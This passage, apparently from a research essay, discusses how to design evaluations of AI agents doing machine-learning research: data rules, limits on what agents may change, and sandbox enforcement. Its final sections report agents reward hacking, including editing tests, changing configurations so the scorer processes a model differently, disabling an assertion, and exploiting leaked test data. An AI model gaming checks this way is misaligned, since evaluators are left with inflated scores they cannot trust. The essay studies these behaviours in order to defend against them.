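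Evaluators can resolve much of the dispute by measuring the generator and the procedure separately. Suppose an agent raises a small model's score from 50 to 60 by training it on solutions that a strong model wrote and revised in an elaborate loop. A reviewer generates the same number of solutions from the same strong model with a one-line prompt, trains the small model on those, and gets 58. The generator accounts for 8 points and the agent's procedure for 2. The reviewer can also rerun the loop with the small model as its own generator. This check is harsher because a good procedure may need a capable generator, much as SDPO failed on a very small model.

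Excluding imported knowledge seems the better default for a test of algorithmic invention, but the rule should depend on where the text came from, not on whether a model wrote it.

### Methods that train on a model's own output

SDPO and training on a model's own correct answers both work without a stronger model. In SDPO, the model rereads its answers with feedback in view and learns from the difference the feedback makes. Many reviewers would call SDPO an algorithm and filtering for correct answers data work, but there is no clean mathematical division between them.

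Let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the model gives answer *y* to a question, and let *r*(*y*) be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The simplest form of reinforcement learning tries to increase the expected reward:

J = Σ<sub>y</sub> *p*(*y*) *r*(*y*)

To do so, the training program changes the weights in the direction of the gradient:

∇J = Σ<sub>y</sub> *p*(*y*) *r*(*y*) ∇log *p*(*y*)

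Wrong answers have *r*(*y*) = 0 and drop out of the sum. The remaining terms make each correct answer more probable, in the same way as supervised fine-tuning on those answers. As long as the answers come from the model's current weights, filtering followed by imitation changes the weights in the same direction as basic reinforcement learning. Reviewers could therefore correctly describe the same submission as either a data filter or a learning algorithm.

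GRPO differs by subtracting the group's average reward, so it also discourages wrong answers and gives extra weight to correct answers to hard questions. This changes the algorithm, but an agent could approximate part of it with data alone, for example by including more copies of those correct answers.

SDPO trains a model using feedback on its failed answers. It compares probabilities token by token and never writes out a corrected answer. An agent could instead use the same feedback to create a file of synthetic examples. It would show the model its failed answer and the error message, ask it to write a corrected answer, and then train it to produce that correction from the question alone. Here too, a rule that credits SDPO but rejects the file would reward the form in which the agent expressed the idea.

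Asking where the knowledge came from gives a more consistent answer, because both versions draw on the same model and the same error messages. It also catches a case that a rule about training text alone would miss. An agent could replace the error messages with a stronger model's comments on each mistake, which would bring in outside knowledge through the feedback without changing SDPO's training code.

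Evaluators also have to define the model's "own" output. SDPO worked best with a teacher held close to the model's starting weights, so the teacher and the student were not quite identical. PostTrainBench's auditor allows further training of any model that the agent derived from the supplied one, which is a sensible definition for a related purpose. But if evaluators applied that definition to data generation, an agent could train a copy of the model on a stronger model's solutions and then use the copy as a permitted generator. To prevent this, the evaluator has to apply the data rule to every model in the chain.

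### What existing evaluations allow

The BabyLM Challenge is an annual competition in which researchers train language models on roughly as much text as a person might encounter while growing up. Its main track allows 100 million words, and a smaller one allows 10 million. Since the aim is to learn efficiently from limited text, a large model's help could defeat the purpose. In an older FAQ, BabyLM banned pretrained models for any purpose, including data augmentation.

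The 2026 rules replace that ban with a limit. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) explains that a team may now use an outside model from an approved list to write training text or to give feedback, which can stand in for a child's conversations with a parent. Every word the outside model writes counts towards the limit. In the main track, the outside model may also give no more than 100 million numerical rewards, so the organisers treat rewards as a form of input too.

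A team's submitted model may not have access to the outside model's weights, internal states or output probabilities. A team may use the probabilities only if it counts all the outside model's training text against its own budget. This effectively bans using the probabilities of ordinary large models, which are trained on trillions of words.

The organisers call this a ban on distillation, but the questions and answers in the same document allow "distilling" as a way to produce the 100 million words. The two statements are consistent only if the ban covers probabilities and the permission covers text. One entry, *babylm 2026 mtl stage2* (2026), uses the narrow meaning. Its description says that two approved Qwen models "generated (not distilled)" its synthetic text from prompts that described the tasks. This would count as distillation under the broader definition in Lambert's lecture, which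 covers any transfer of capability from a stronger model to a student. An evaluator who writes "no distillation" without defining it invites the same confusion.

Not every organiser has made the change. Chinese BabyLM's *Participation Guidelines* forbid distilling from existing large models and require training to start from random weights. It isn't clear that the looser English rules have let entries gain much ability from other models. In 2025 the English competition had a separate track for learning through interaction with other models, and none of its entries beat the models in the main track. However, few teams entered it, and a team trying only to win might use a teacher model more aggressively.

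PostTrainBench restricts the source of data much less. Agents may use any data except the test data, but they may not start from a different model or use the OpenAI API to generate examples. The auditor lets them download and run other models, so the written rules seem to allow training text written by a downloaded model. When the auditor finds a violation, the run gets the untrained model's score. Opus 4.6 still had the highest average, despite 12 flags in 84 runs.

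These rules suit Rank and colleagues, who want to measure how well agents can do post-training. They expect agents to need distillation from stronger models, reinforcement learning or new methods to reach about 50%, the level of the official models, and they want the benchmark to register all of these. An evaluator who used the same rules to test invention could not tell which of these methods produced the score.

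In *InnovatorBench*, 12 of the 20 tasks are about data, and the rules differ by task. In one, the agent must generate reasoning examples with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and train a 7-billion-parameter one on them, which is distillation. In another, the training settings are fixed and the agent must choose the best 800 mathematics problems from 10,000. In a loss-design task, the agent must leave GRPO's way of generating attempts unchanged and improve the calculation that follows. *InnovatorBench* reports results for each category separately, so weak algorithm design is visible even when an agent does well on the data tasks.

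An agent assigned to create data may still do it without much thought. When agents failed to generate proper explanations for a set of question-and-answer pairs, they often used a template that opened with a promise to analyse the problem step by step and then stated the answer without any reasoning.

### One submission under five rules

An invented submission shows how much the choice of rule matters. A small model scores 50 on a mathematics test after training with GRPO. An agent raises the score to 62 with four changes:

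- a new loss function, worth 3 points
- extra training on the model's own correct answers, worth 2 points
- a million words of solutions from a stronger model, worth 5 points
- 300 worked examples that the agent wrote itself, worth 2 points

To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the effects add up.

| Rule | What the evaluator credits | Credited score |
|---|---|---|
| Ban all generated data | The loss function | 53 |
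| Ban outside generators, including the agent | The loss function and the model's own answers | 55 |
| Charge generated text to a word budget | Everything that fits | Up to 62 |
| Fix the dataset | The loss function, and perhaps the model's own answers | 53 or 55 |
| Report data gains separately | Everything, in two parts | 62, with 7 to 9 points listed as data gains |

**A ban on all generated data**, taken literally, would disqualify SDPO and even the GRPO baseline, since both train on the model's own attempts. Yet it would let the agent add solutions written by people, which could import as much knowledge as the stronger model's solutions. Reviewers could also disagree about whether rewritten text counts as generated. For example, one study in the BabyLM proceedings used a language model to simplify human-written passages and trained new models on the result, so the content came from people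 but the wording came from a model.

**Banning outside generators** is closer to what a test of invention needs, if the rule names the agent as a banned generator. If the rule mentions only "other models", an agent could reasonably think that its own 300 examples are allowed, and the credited score would become 57. The rule still allows solutions written by people unless the evaluator bans those separately. It also excludes real research on how to get good data out of a strong model, including work like *Autodata*.

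**Generated text can count toward the dataset's word limit.** If the limit is 10 million words and the original dataset already fills it, the agent has to delete a million words to make room for the stronger model's solutions. If the deleted text was worth one point, the score falls to 61, and the agent keeps nearly all the gain from the stronger model. The limit counts every word equally, whether the teacher is excellent or poor, so it restricts the quantity of help but not its quality.

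The budget can also penalise methods it shouldn't. Eight attempts at each of 10,000 questions, at 500 words an attempt, come to 40 million words. If the model's own attempts count, an ordinary reinforcement learning run like this uses four times the limit. Choshen and colleagues have a better rule for data augmentation, which counts the text used to train the generator. A team can split its words between two models, have both generate more text, and train a third on all of it. This brings in no knowledge from outside the budget, however much the models write.

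**The evaluator can fix the dataset**, supplying the questions and answers and letting the agent change only how the model learns from them. The evaluator has to say whether "dataset" includes the model's attempts, since that determines whether the result is 53 or 55. This rule excludes an agent that discovers a good way for a model to invent its own practice questions. But the agent could still put its worked examples into the prompt that the model reads during training, or write a reward function that gives credit for particular steps the agent knows to be right. Either would bring back the 2 points without changing the dataset.

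**Reporting data gains separately** discards nothing and lets readers who care about data work see it. But many readers will quote only the 62. The evaluator must also run more training to split the total, and the split can depend on the order in which components are added or removed. Suppose the new loss function adds 3 points to the baseline but only 1 point once the stronger model's solutions are in place, because both correct the same mistakes. Removing the loss function from the full submission would then lower the score by only 1 point. Testing it without those out-of-scope solutions gives the in-scope gain of 3 points. Evaluators should choose that calculation before they see any results.

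For an evaluation aimed at algorithms, as InnovationEval was, a combination works better than any of these alone. The evaluator can fix the questions, let the model train on its own output, treat the agent as an outside generator, and report any other data gains separately. The rule might read:

> Training text may come only from the supplied dataset or from the model you are training, including earlier versions trained under these rules. Feedback and rewards may come only from the supplied checker or from that model. If you, another model or a person adds solutions or comments, we will report the resulting gains separately and will not count them towards the main score.

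SDPO passes because its sample solutions come from the student model and its error messages come from the checker. In the example, the main score would be 55, with 7 points reported separately. The agent still has to write prompts and code, and some of what it knows will enter through them. An instruction to "check each step" is general advice that could belong to a new method, while a page of algebra tricks is closer to a hidden set of solutions. A reviewer will have to decide where a prompt falls between the two.

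## Choosing which parts of the system the agent may change

An agent can obey a rule about training text and still raise its score by enlarging the model or training for twice as long. The evaluator therefore also has to decide which other parts of the system the agent may change. The evaluator can write this decision as a forbidden list, which excludes specific changes and allows the rest, or as a permitted list, which specifies the parts the agent may change and freezes the rest.

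PostTrainBench relies mainly on a forbidden list, while the loss-design task in InnovatorBench, which opens only one calculation in GRPO, uses a permitted list.

### One training script under both lists

Take a script that trains a neural network to recognise objects in photographs. It has six parts:

- data: the labelled photographs, and the code that groups them into batches
- architecture: the structure of the network, including how many weights it has
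- loss: the formula that measures the network's errors
- optimizer: the procedure that turns those errors into a change in each weight
- schedule: how large the changes are at each stage, and how long training lasts
- evaluation: the code that tests the finished network on new photographs

Suppose the evaluator wants a better way for the network to learn from its errors. A forbidden list might read "Do not add photographs, enlarge the network or alter the evaluation." A permitted list might read "You may change the loss and the optimizer." The evaluator did not think of the following five changes when writing either list.

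| What the agent does | Forbidden list | Permitted list | Is it the intended kind of innovation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from weights that it trained the day before | Counts | Excluded | No |
| Doubles the length of training | Counts | Excluded | No |
| Shows the network easy photographs first | Counts | Excluded | Arguably |
| Tests an average of the weights from late in training, instead of the final weights | Disputed | Excluded | Yes |
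| Writes a loss that compares the network's answers with those of a stronger, downloaded network | Counts | Counts | No |

A list of forbidden changes usually allows a change that nobody foresaw, so the typical mistake is to give credit for a trivial way to raise the score. Someone may notice this mistake, because people tend to investigate a suspiciously high score. A list of permitted changes usually excludes the unforeseen change, and the typical mistake is then to rule out a good idea. Nobody notices this mistake, because the results don't show that the agent might have tried averaging the weights, for example, if the list had allowed it.

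A permitted list is still the better starting point for a test of invention, because real inventions are rare. In *Beyond Final Scores*, agents that departed from standard techniques had more often found a loophole than a new method. An evaluator who credits every unforeseen change will therefore mostly credit changes that aren't discoveries.

An agent can use a downloaded network in its loss function without violating either a list of permitted changes or a list of prohibited ones. The permitted list controls only where the agent may write code, and a loss function can contain almost any code, so the permitted list still needs a few prohibitions.

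### One component: MLS-Bench

Evaluations can differ greatly in how much of the system they let the agent change. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is at the narrow end. It has 140 tasks across 12 areas of machine learning, and in each one the agent has to improve a single component, such as a training objective or a block of the network.

Lyu and colleagues require the editable region to be just wide enough to hold every established strong method for the problem. They then rewrite each method inside the region and check that it reproduces its published performance. If one falls short, they revise the task or discard it. This is a more thorough version of checking the reference method against the draft rules, because it tests the limit by running code.

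Some settings are part of the method being tested, while others define the experiment. In a task about optimizers, the learning-rate schedule, which controls the size of the weight updates, is part of the method, so the agent may edit it. The number of passes through the data and the batch size (how many examples the network sees between updates) must stay within ranges the agent cannot change, and the same ranges apply to human methods. If the agent can alter the network itself, the harness rejects any submission that exceeds a set number of trainable weights.

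Gains also have to hold across each task's settings, of which there are at least three. These may be different datasets, environments or model sizes. On each measure, the worst human baseline scores 0 and the best scores 50. The task score is the geometric mean across settings, which penalizes a method that fails in any setting. For example, scores of 80, 80 and 10 have an ordinary average of 57 but a geometric mean of 40, the cube root of 80 × 80 × 10. When full-size experiments would cost too much, Lyu and colleagues shrink them, but only as far as the known methods still rank in their published order.

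The agents saw the complete code of the human methods and had up to three test runs. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 36.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 34.9, against 42.6 for the best human method on each task. The human score is below 50 because different methods do best in different settings. The agents outscored the human methods in some areas. In optimization and theory, for example, Opus 4.6 scored 50.1 and the human methods 41.3. These models date from early 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to current agents, but the experiments on the limits remain useful.

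In one experiment, Lyu and colleagues removed the ceiling on model size. Average scores did not consistently rise, but some agents beat the best human method simply by submitting a bigger network. In another, they widened the editable region. The agents did no better, and often used the extra room for changes unrelated to the task, which introduced errors and lowered their scores. The narrower region therefore seems to have held these agents back very little.

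The restriction could hinder a more inventive agent far more. An editable region just wide enough for every known method may be too narrow for an unknown one, and Lyu and colleagues' reproduction check cannot detect this because it can only test methods that already exist.

### A whole training algorithm: AlgoPerf

AlgoPerf, a benchmark from the engineering consortium MLCommons, lets entrants change a larger part of the system. Its entrants are human researchers, but its designers, like someone testing an agent, wanted to credit only better training algorithms. The field needed such a test because its claims repeatedly failed to hold up. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) describes one case in which researchers reported that a new optimizer, RAdam, beat the popular Adam, but others then found that Adam did about as well once they tuned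 how it starts up.

AlgoPerf entrants originally submitted four functions, which updated the weights, initialized the algorithm's state (including its schedule), selected the training examples, and set the batch size. The benchmark's code did everything else. The score depends on how quickly the algorithm reaches a target accuracy on each of several workloads, which are combinations of dataset, model, loss and target.

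As a rule of thumb, Dahl and colleagues count anything that could be applied to a generic workload as part of the training algorithm, and exclude anything that makes sense only for particular workloads. Entrants may show the network easy examples first, since any dataset has easier and harder examples, but they may not create extra examples by flipping photographs, because flipping would be useless for text. They may also adjust the strength of dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, where a model already has it. They may not add dropout elsewhere, because that requires knowing how the model is built.

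This test suits agent evaluations because it applies to the idea, regardless of which file the agent puts it in. It also shows that the permitted list for the photograph script, "the loss and the optimizer", was too narrow. The list excluded the easy-first ordering and the weight averaging, although both would work for almost any network.

#### Tuning to the test

An entrant could make a mediocre training algorithm look good by finding the best settings for each workload in advance. AlgoPerf therefore allows only one setting, the batch size, to differ by workload. In one version of the contest, entrants supply a single range of settings for all workloads and the organisers try a handful of values from it. In the stricter self-tuning version, nobody adjusts the settings from outside, and any time the algorithm spends adjusting itself counts towards its score.

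The choice of what an agent may change can decide which algorithm wins. In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) tried 100 combinations of settings for each of several optimizers on nine workloads. They scored speed, partly by extrapolation, as the time budget divided by the time needed to reach the target. With the best settings for each workload, the optimizer Muon averaged 1.97 and NAdamW, a variant of Adam, averaged 1.51. When each optimizer had to use the same combination on every workload, NAdamW led by 0.99 to 0.93. Evaluators should therefore state whether they allowed workload-specific tuning when they report a result.

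The ban is hard to write precisely. A submission has access to the shapes of a model's weight tables and can use them legitimately, for example to switch to a routine that needs less memory. It could also use them to recognise a particular model and look up the best settings for it. Dahl and colleagues allow the first use and prohibit the second. When code is doubtful, they suggest asking what information it uses and what it does with that information.

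#### Disputes about the spirit of the rules

Dahl and colleagues consider it impossible to write rules that cover every way a submission could get around the benchmark's purpose. They prohibit such submissions in general terms and leave individual rulings to a "spirit jury". Under their guideline, the jury should allow a submission if it would run and do something reasonable on an unseen workload without further human engineering.

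MLPerf, a related benchmark that measures the speed of AI hardware and software, has a more formal procedure. Its review committee can exclude a submission that conflicts with the benchmark's purpose if two-thirds of the submitters agree. The decision sets no precedent, so if the organisers want it to apply to future submissions, they must add it to the rules.

#### What happened inside the limit

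AlgoPerf's interface allowed submitters to make meaningful improvements. The first competition drew 18 submissions. Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025) report in *Accelerating Neural Network Training* that the winner trained models about 28% faster on average than a well-tuned baseline. The self-tuning winner, Schedule-Free AdamW, was about 8% faster than its own baseline.

Schedule-Free AdamW also shows how a reasonable limit can obstruct a valid method. It replaces the learning-rate schedule with weight averaging, computing each update at one set of weights and passing a different, averaged set to the evaluation. Some networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale signals using running statistics that must match the weights being evaluated. In the first competition the statistics did not match, so the method did badly on one image-recognition network. The organisers later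 gave entrants more control over the statistics and added a fifth function that prepares the weights for evaluation. Kasimbeg and colleagues report that with these changes, training on that network became stable, though the method still missed the target.

The interface was poorly suited to weight averaging because its designers had assumed that algorithms would test the same weights they train. Human entrants could point this out in working-group discussions, and the organisers widened the limit, but an agent in a sandbox usually has nobody to report such a problem to.

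A list of permitted changes also cannot establish that a submission's result came from the idea it is named after. Second place in the 2026 results went to a submission named after AdEMAMix, which adds a slow-moving memory of past updates to AdamW, another variant of Adam. The submission phased in this memory over 500,000 steps, but no workload ran for much more than 113,000, so the memory was barely used and the submission was in effect a well-tuned AdamW. A version that did use the memory came twelfth out of thirteen. Every change in the second-place submission was within the rules, but someone who read only the leaderboard would have wrongly credited the memory for its result.

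### Several components at once: DiscoGen

An evaluator can also vary how much of the system the agent may change. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced DiscoGen, a program that generates research tasks from 14 areas of machine learning. It divides each area's code into modules, such as the loss, the optimizer and the network, and marks each module as editable or fixed.

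DiscoGen also tests the agent's algorithm on different problems from the ones the agent used to develop it. In one task, the agent designs a loss and a network for reinforcement learning, and can experiment with two simulated environments, Ant and Freeway. The score comes from training with the finished algorithm in two others, Pusher and Craftax. DiscoGen creates the code for these two only after the agent has finished.

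The number of possible tasks in an area is

N = 2 · 3 · *b* · (2<sup>*m*</sup> − 1) · (3<sup>*d*</sup> − 2<sup>*d*+1</sup> + 1)

where *m* is the number of modules, *d* the number of datasets and *b* the number of versions of the underlying code. Each module is either editable or fixed, and at least one must be editable, which gives 2<sup>*m*</sup> − 1 choices. Each dataset serves for discovery, for judging or for neither, which gives 3<sup>*d*</sup> choices. The remaining terms remove the cases where discovery or judging has no dataset. The 2 and the 3 are for the choice of starting code and of what to measure. Predicting greenhouse gases has two modules, four datasets and one version of the code, so it yields 6 × 3 × 50 = 900 tasks. Across all 14 areas the total is about 99 billion, though many of these differ only slightly.

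Goldie and colleagues tested three open-weight models on a fixed selection of tasks, starting from files that contained little more than the required inputs and outputs. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced a valid solution 71% of the time when one module was editable. When every module was editable, its rate fell to 41%, and GPT-OSS 120B's fell from 60% to 18%. Each extra module gives the agent another chance to write code that crashes. A wide limit therefore tests programming more heavily, and a low score is then weak evidence that the agent lacks ideas.

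Starting code can act as an unwritten scope limit. When Goldie and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3.2 working baseline code to edit on a set of quick tasks, its rate of valid solutions rose from 75% to 92%, but its algorithms often stayed close to the baseline. An evaluator who wants departures from the baseline may have to supply less code and accept more failures.

### An open approach: ResearchGym

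In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) leave the approach almost entirely to the agent. They chose five papers that had won recognition at leading conferences in 2025 and kept each paper's datasets, baseline methods and evaluation code, but removed the method it introduced. To check that nothing else was missing, they put the method back and confirmed that it came close to its published scores. The agent had to beat the baselines in any way it could. It was only barred from breaking integrity rules, such as the one against tampering with the evaluation, and from exceeding resource limits, normally 12 hours and $10 of model use.

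An agent running on GPT-5 beat the strongest baseline in one of 15 runs. In that run, it worked on a method for explaining which parts of a signal led a model to its prediction. It scored 0.589 on one of the task's two measures, above the original paper's 0.463, but its score of 0.525 on the other was below the baseline's 0.573. Across all runs, the agent completed only about a quarter of the sub-tasks.

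Giving the agents freedom did not lead them to try varied approaches. Garikaparthi and colleagues examined more than 20 attempts at a continual learning task, in which a model has to learn new things without forgetting old ones. All of the attempts combined small add-on sets of weights with a penalty for changing weights that had mattered earlier, though the agents gave these methods different names. In other tasks, too, the agents settled early on one approach, often one suggested by the baseline code, and then made small adjustments to it.

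If the scope limit is wide, it doesn't explain an agent's lack of new ideas, but other explanations remain. When Garikaparthi and colleagues told the agent the central idea of the continual-learning paper, it reached 78.5% accuracy, still below the baseline's 86.8%.

| Evaluation | What the agent or entrant may change | How gains must carry over |
|---|---|---|
| MLS-Bench | One component, within a cap on model size | At least three settings |
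| AlgoPerf | The training algorithm, through five functions | One algorithm for nine workloads |
| DiscoGen | Any chosen set of modules | Hidden datasets |
| ResearchGym | Almost anything except the evaluation | The original paper's own tests |

### What a narrow limit costs

Some good ideas involve more than one component. Schedule-Free AdamW involves the optimizer, the schedule and the evaluation. SDPO changes the loss, but it also depends on the error messages and the teacher's prompt. If an evaluator lets the agent edit only the loss function, and that function receives only rewards and probabilities, the agent could not implement SDPO even if it understood exactly why the method works.

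Freezing the length of training can also favour one method over another, as it would have with SDPO and GRPO. Wen and colleagues, cited by Kasimbeg and colleagues, found that Muon does best in shorter training runs and that two rival optimizers overtake it in longer ones. The frozen length and settings are usually those that suited the baseline, which puts the new method at a disadvantage.

Narrow tasks also limit what the evaluator can conclude. In a narrow task, someone has already picked the question, found the component worth changing and set up the experiments. Researchers spend much of their effort on this work, so an agent could do well on many narrow tasks and still be bad at research.

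There is some evidence that narrow tasks spare agents the decisions they handle worst. In five tasks on pre-training language models, Lyu and colleagues normally gave agents three full-size training runs. In a variation, they turned the computing power from two of those runs into a budget that the agent could divide among smaller experiments. This gave the agents more options, but four of the five agents did worse, and only GPT-5.4 improved. A score from the fixed version would have overstated how well the other four manage research on their own.

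Narrow tests are still useful because they rule out many possible explanations for a failure. In an open task, an agent could fail because of a poor idea, a crash or a badly used budget. But "this agent can improve a loss function" is a much smaller claim than "this agent can do machine-learning research", and headline writers tend to replace the first with the second.

### Recovering some of what the limit excludes

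Evaluators can replace some prohibitions with transfer tests, which measure how well a method works on problems the agent did not use to develop it. For example, an agent may tune its method to one dataset. A ban on excessive tuning is hard to define and even harder to enforce. If the evaluator instead scores the method on a hidden dataset, the agent can tune freely, because tuning that suits only the visible data will not raise its score. The evaluator can then let the agent change more of the system.

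In Goldie and colleagues' results, the fixed baseline's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 was higher on hidden problems than on those the agent had practised on, at 146 points rather than 98 on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess. By the usual Elo formula, the baseline would win about 70% of comparisons on the hidden problems and about 64% on the practised ones. Testing only on the practised problems would therefore have modestly overstated the agent's performance relative to the baseline.

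Long searches seem to make the problem worse. With up to three test runs, most agents in MLS-Bench narrowed the gap between their scores on familiar settings and on a deliberately different one. Lyu and colleagues then tried two automated methods that refine solutions over many rounds, and hid one of three settings. Scores on the visible settings held steady or rose, while scores on the hidden setting fell. An agent with thousands of GPU-hours, as in InnovationEval, has far more opportunity to fit its method to whatever it can measure.

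The results from AlgoPerf were less encouraging. Dahl and colleagues published three variants of each workload, with changes such as a different activation function (the simple formula that each unit in a network applies to its input). The organisers drew the variants used for scoring only after entrants had submitted their final code. A submission that failed on a variant lost its score on the original workload. This rule cancelled about 8% of the original scores in the main contest, but ignoring the variants would have changed the ranking only by swapping two entries. Kasimbeg and colleagues recommended replacing the variants with one or two ordinary workloads, because the variants took a great deal of computing and human effort.

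They also point out that the variants may have discouraged people from over-specialising, an effect that can't be seen in the final rankings. AlgoPerf already required one algorithm to work on eight quite different workloads, so it had a demanding transfer test before anyone added the variants. An agent evaluation with a single dataset has no such test and would probably gain more from a hidden dataset.

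Transfer tests cannot replace every prohibition. A network that is bigger, learned from a stronger model or trained for longer will usually do better on the hidden data too, even though these changes involve no invention. The evaluator therefore needs a cap on model size, a rule on outside knowledge and a limit on compute, regardless of the results on the hidden data.

The evaluator can also run the same agent on the same problem with only the integrity and resource rules, and publish both scores. Suppose the agent achieves 10% of the reference gain under the narrow limit and 80% without it. Readers learn that the agent is good at improving models but finds most of its improvements outside the permitted part. Someone has to read the submission to learn whether the extra 70 points came from a clever combination of components or from a large number of model-written examples.

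The two scores should come from separate runs. An agent with complete freedom will probably go for the easiest gains, as the agents in PostTrainBench did when they concentrated on data. Subtracting the out-of-scope gains from that run's score may understate what the agent could have achieved if it had spent all its time on the algorithm. Separate runs roughly double the compute needed, which matters when one attempt can use 3,000 GPU-hours.

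A contest can instead let entrants pursue high scores with a wide range of methods and judge the ideas separately. The Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* describe prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 in addition to those for high scores. The center awards these at its discretion to the method that most improves understanding of the problem, which is to estimate how randomly generated neural networks behave by examining their weights. It is less interested in methods that depend on heavy sampling, finely tuned constants or indecipherable code, though entrants can still use these to compete for the score prizes. This arrangement avoids the drawbacks of a narrow limit, but it relies entirely on expert judgement, and an evaluator would struggle to compare results from year to year.

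### A procedure for choosing the width

For a test of invention, the evidence favours a permitted list somewhat wider than the known methods need, with a few explicit prohibitions and a hidden test. An evaluator can arrive at one as follows:

1. Write the sentence you hope to publish if the agent succeeds. "The agent found a better loss function" calls for a narrow limit. "The agent can do post-training research" calls for an open one.
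2. Collect the reference method and several other strong methods, including at least one that cuts across the obvious components. For each, list the parts it changes and the information it needs. For SDPO, the list would include the loss, the teacher's prompt, the error messages and a second, slower-changing copy of the weights.
3. Open those parts and freeze the rest. Implement every method on the list inside the limit, and check that each one reproduces its published result.
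4. Add some room beyond what the known methods use. AlgoPerf's generic-workload test is a good guide: if a change would make sense for an unfamiliar model and dataset, allow it unless it conflicts with the sentence from step 1. In the photograph script, this would admit weight averaging and the ordering of examples.
5. Search the permitted parts for trivial routes and forbid them by name. Typical ones are extra weights, a downloaded network inside the loss, and stored settings for a model that the code recognises.
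6. Hold back at least one dataset and, if you can afford it, one model size. Publish the range of possible hidden tests, but draw the actual ones after the agent has submitted its final method.
7. Give the agent a file in which to describe any idea that the limit prevented it from trying. This costs almost nothing and gives you some record of what a permitted list excludes. If several agents run into the same obstacle, consider moving the boundary in the next version.
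8. Name the people who will rule on doubtful cases. Have them write down what information the disputed code used and what it did with it, so that the next version of the rules can include the answer.
9. If the budget allows, run the agent again without the permitted list and publish that score next to the first. If money is short, run the open version on fewer seeds and say so, because it supports a broader but less precise claim.

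## Enforcing the limit inside the test environment

A computer can enforce rules about access or quantity by refusing to open a file, blocking a connection or rejecting a network with too many weights. Rules about meaning are harder to enforce, because no program can reliably tell whether a prompt contains general advice or a disguised set of solutions. Many scope limits involve both kinds of rule. For example, a sandbox can help enforce a ban on outside training text by blocking access to other models, but the agent can still type in solutions it already knows, and a person has to recognise them.

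Each of the main technical measures closes one trivial route and leaves another open, so an evaluator needs several of them.

### Protecting the scorer

The simplest measure is to make the data and the scoring code read-only. The agent then can't raise its score by rewriting the scorer or substituting easier questions, but it can still read those files and exploit what it finds.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents small prediction tasks with a read-only scorer and planted a shortcut in each task's data. In one task, the training data overlapped with the visible test data, so an agent could look up part of the answer instead of learning to predict it. AI judges classified 57.1% of all runs as reward hacking.

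Agents may also tamper more when they can see the scoring code. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the nonprofit evaluator METR found that OpenAI's o3 gamed the AI research tasks in RE-Bench more than 43 times as often as the software tasks in HCAST. One possible reason is that o3 could see the whole scoring function in RE-Bench, though those tasks may also have been harder.

A stronger measure is to move the finished submission out of the agent's environment and score it with a clean copy of the code, as RSI Bench does, so that the agent's changes to its own copy don't affect the score. CAISI saw five models edit the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. None gained anything, because the harness restored the tests before scoring. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, a 2026 guideline, recommends adding the tests just before they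 run, so that the agent can't read them either. It also argues against restricting the agent's permissions inside its own workspace, because agents then waste time on obstacles unrelated to the task. Evaluators have less need for such restrictions if they keep the scorer outside that workspace.

A clean scorer still has to run the agent's program or load its model, and either can interfere with the scoring. In PostTrainBench, Rank and colleagues found that one agent had changed its model's configuration so that the unmodified scoring script would process the model differently. The agent disclosed this in its final message. The evaluator can reduce this risk by running the submission in one environment and passing only its answers to a scorer in another. A clean copy of the scorer also keeps any flaw in the original, which is why o4-mini could pass a bug-fixing test by disabling an assertion.

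### Hiding the test data

If the final test uses data that the agent never sees, the agent can't train on the answers or tune its method to particular questions. The hidden data in *BAITBENCH* lacked the planted shortcuts. On the two tasks that involved predicting a number, the median gap between hidden and visible error was 1.005 for runs that the judges classified as reward hacking and 0.012 for the rest. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so the gap doesn't confirm their verdicts, but it shows how misleading a visible score can be.

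An agent that can submit repeatedly and see its score on the hidden test each time can gradually fit its method to that test. Scoring only the final submission prevents this, but the agent can still benefit from distillation because its gains usually carry over to hidden questions.

Hidden tests are also better at correcting a score than at showing how an agent obtained it. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking in programming, found that hidden tests detected little that an AI judge had missed.

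### Testing the two protections separately

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested whether securing the scorer is enough protection by separating two kinds of compromise. In evaluator tampering, the agent changes the code that computes or reports the score. In train/test leakage, the training code reads held-out data or labels. The benchmark's three tasks are predicting credit risk, recognising objects in photographs and classifying the sentiment of sentences.

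Each attempt starts in a fresh workspace. The harness records the agent's edits, logs the files that the training code opens, and compares the reported score with a trusted score from a reference calculation. The reported score comes from the workspace's evaluation script, which the agent may have altered. When the scorer is locked, the reference calculation runs from a clean copy outside the workspace, and its result replaces the reported score.

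The harness counts a score mismatch as cheating only if it also finds evidence of changed evaluation code or forbidden file access. Otherwise, it labels the mismatch inconclusive. In control runs where the agent changed nothing and the harness applied neither protection, the scores still disagreed in 11 of 240 attempts, and the harness classified none of those 11 as cheating.

Atinafu and Cohen then ran scripted attacks under four "trust regimes", or combinations of protections:

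| Trust regime | Can the agent change the scorer that counts? | Can training code read the test data? | Tampering succeeded | Leakage succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutable | Yes | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Scorer locked | No | Yes | 0% | 100% |
| Test data blocked | Yes | No | 100% | 0% |
| Fully locked | No | No | 0% | 0% |

Guarding against one kind of compromise gave no protection against the other. The results were the same for both language models, with 120 attempts per model in each regime.

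Atinafu and Cohen also ran agents without an attack script, asking them only to improve the score. These agents tried to tamper with the evaluator in 50% of attempts and never tried to read the test data. Locking the scorer reduced successful tampering to zero. The 50% rate is weak evidence about current agents because it comes from TinyLlama and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which are both small and old. The rate was also the same for both models when pooled across two agent designs, so it may reflect the designs more than the models' tendencies.

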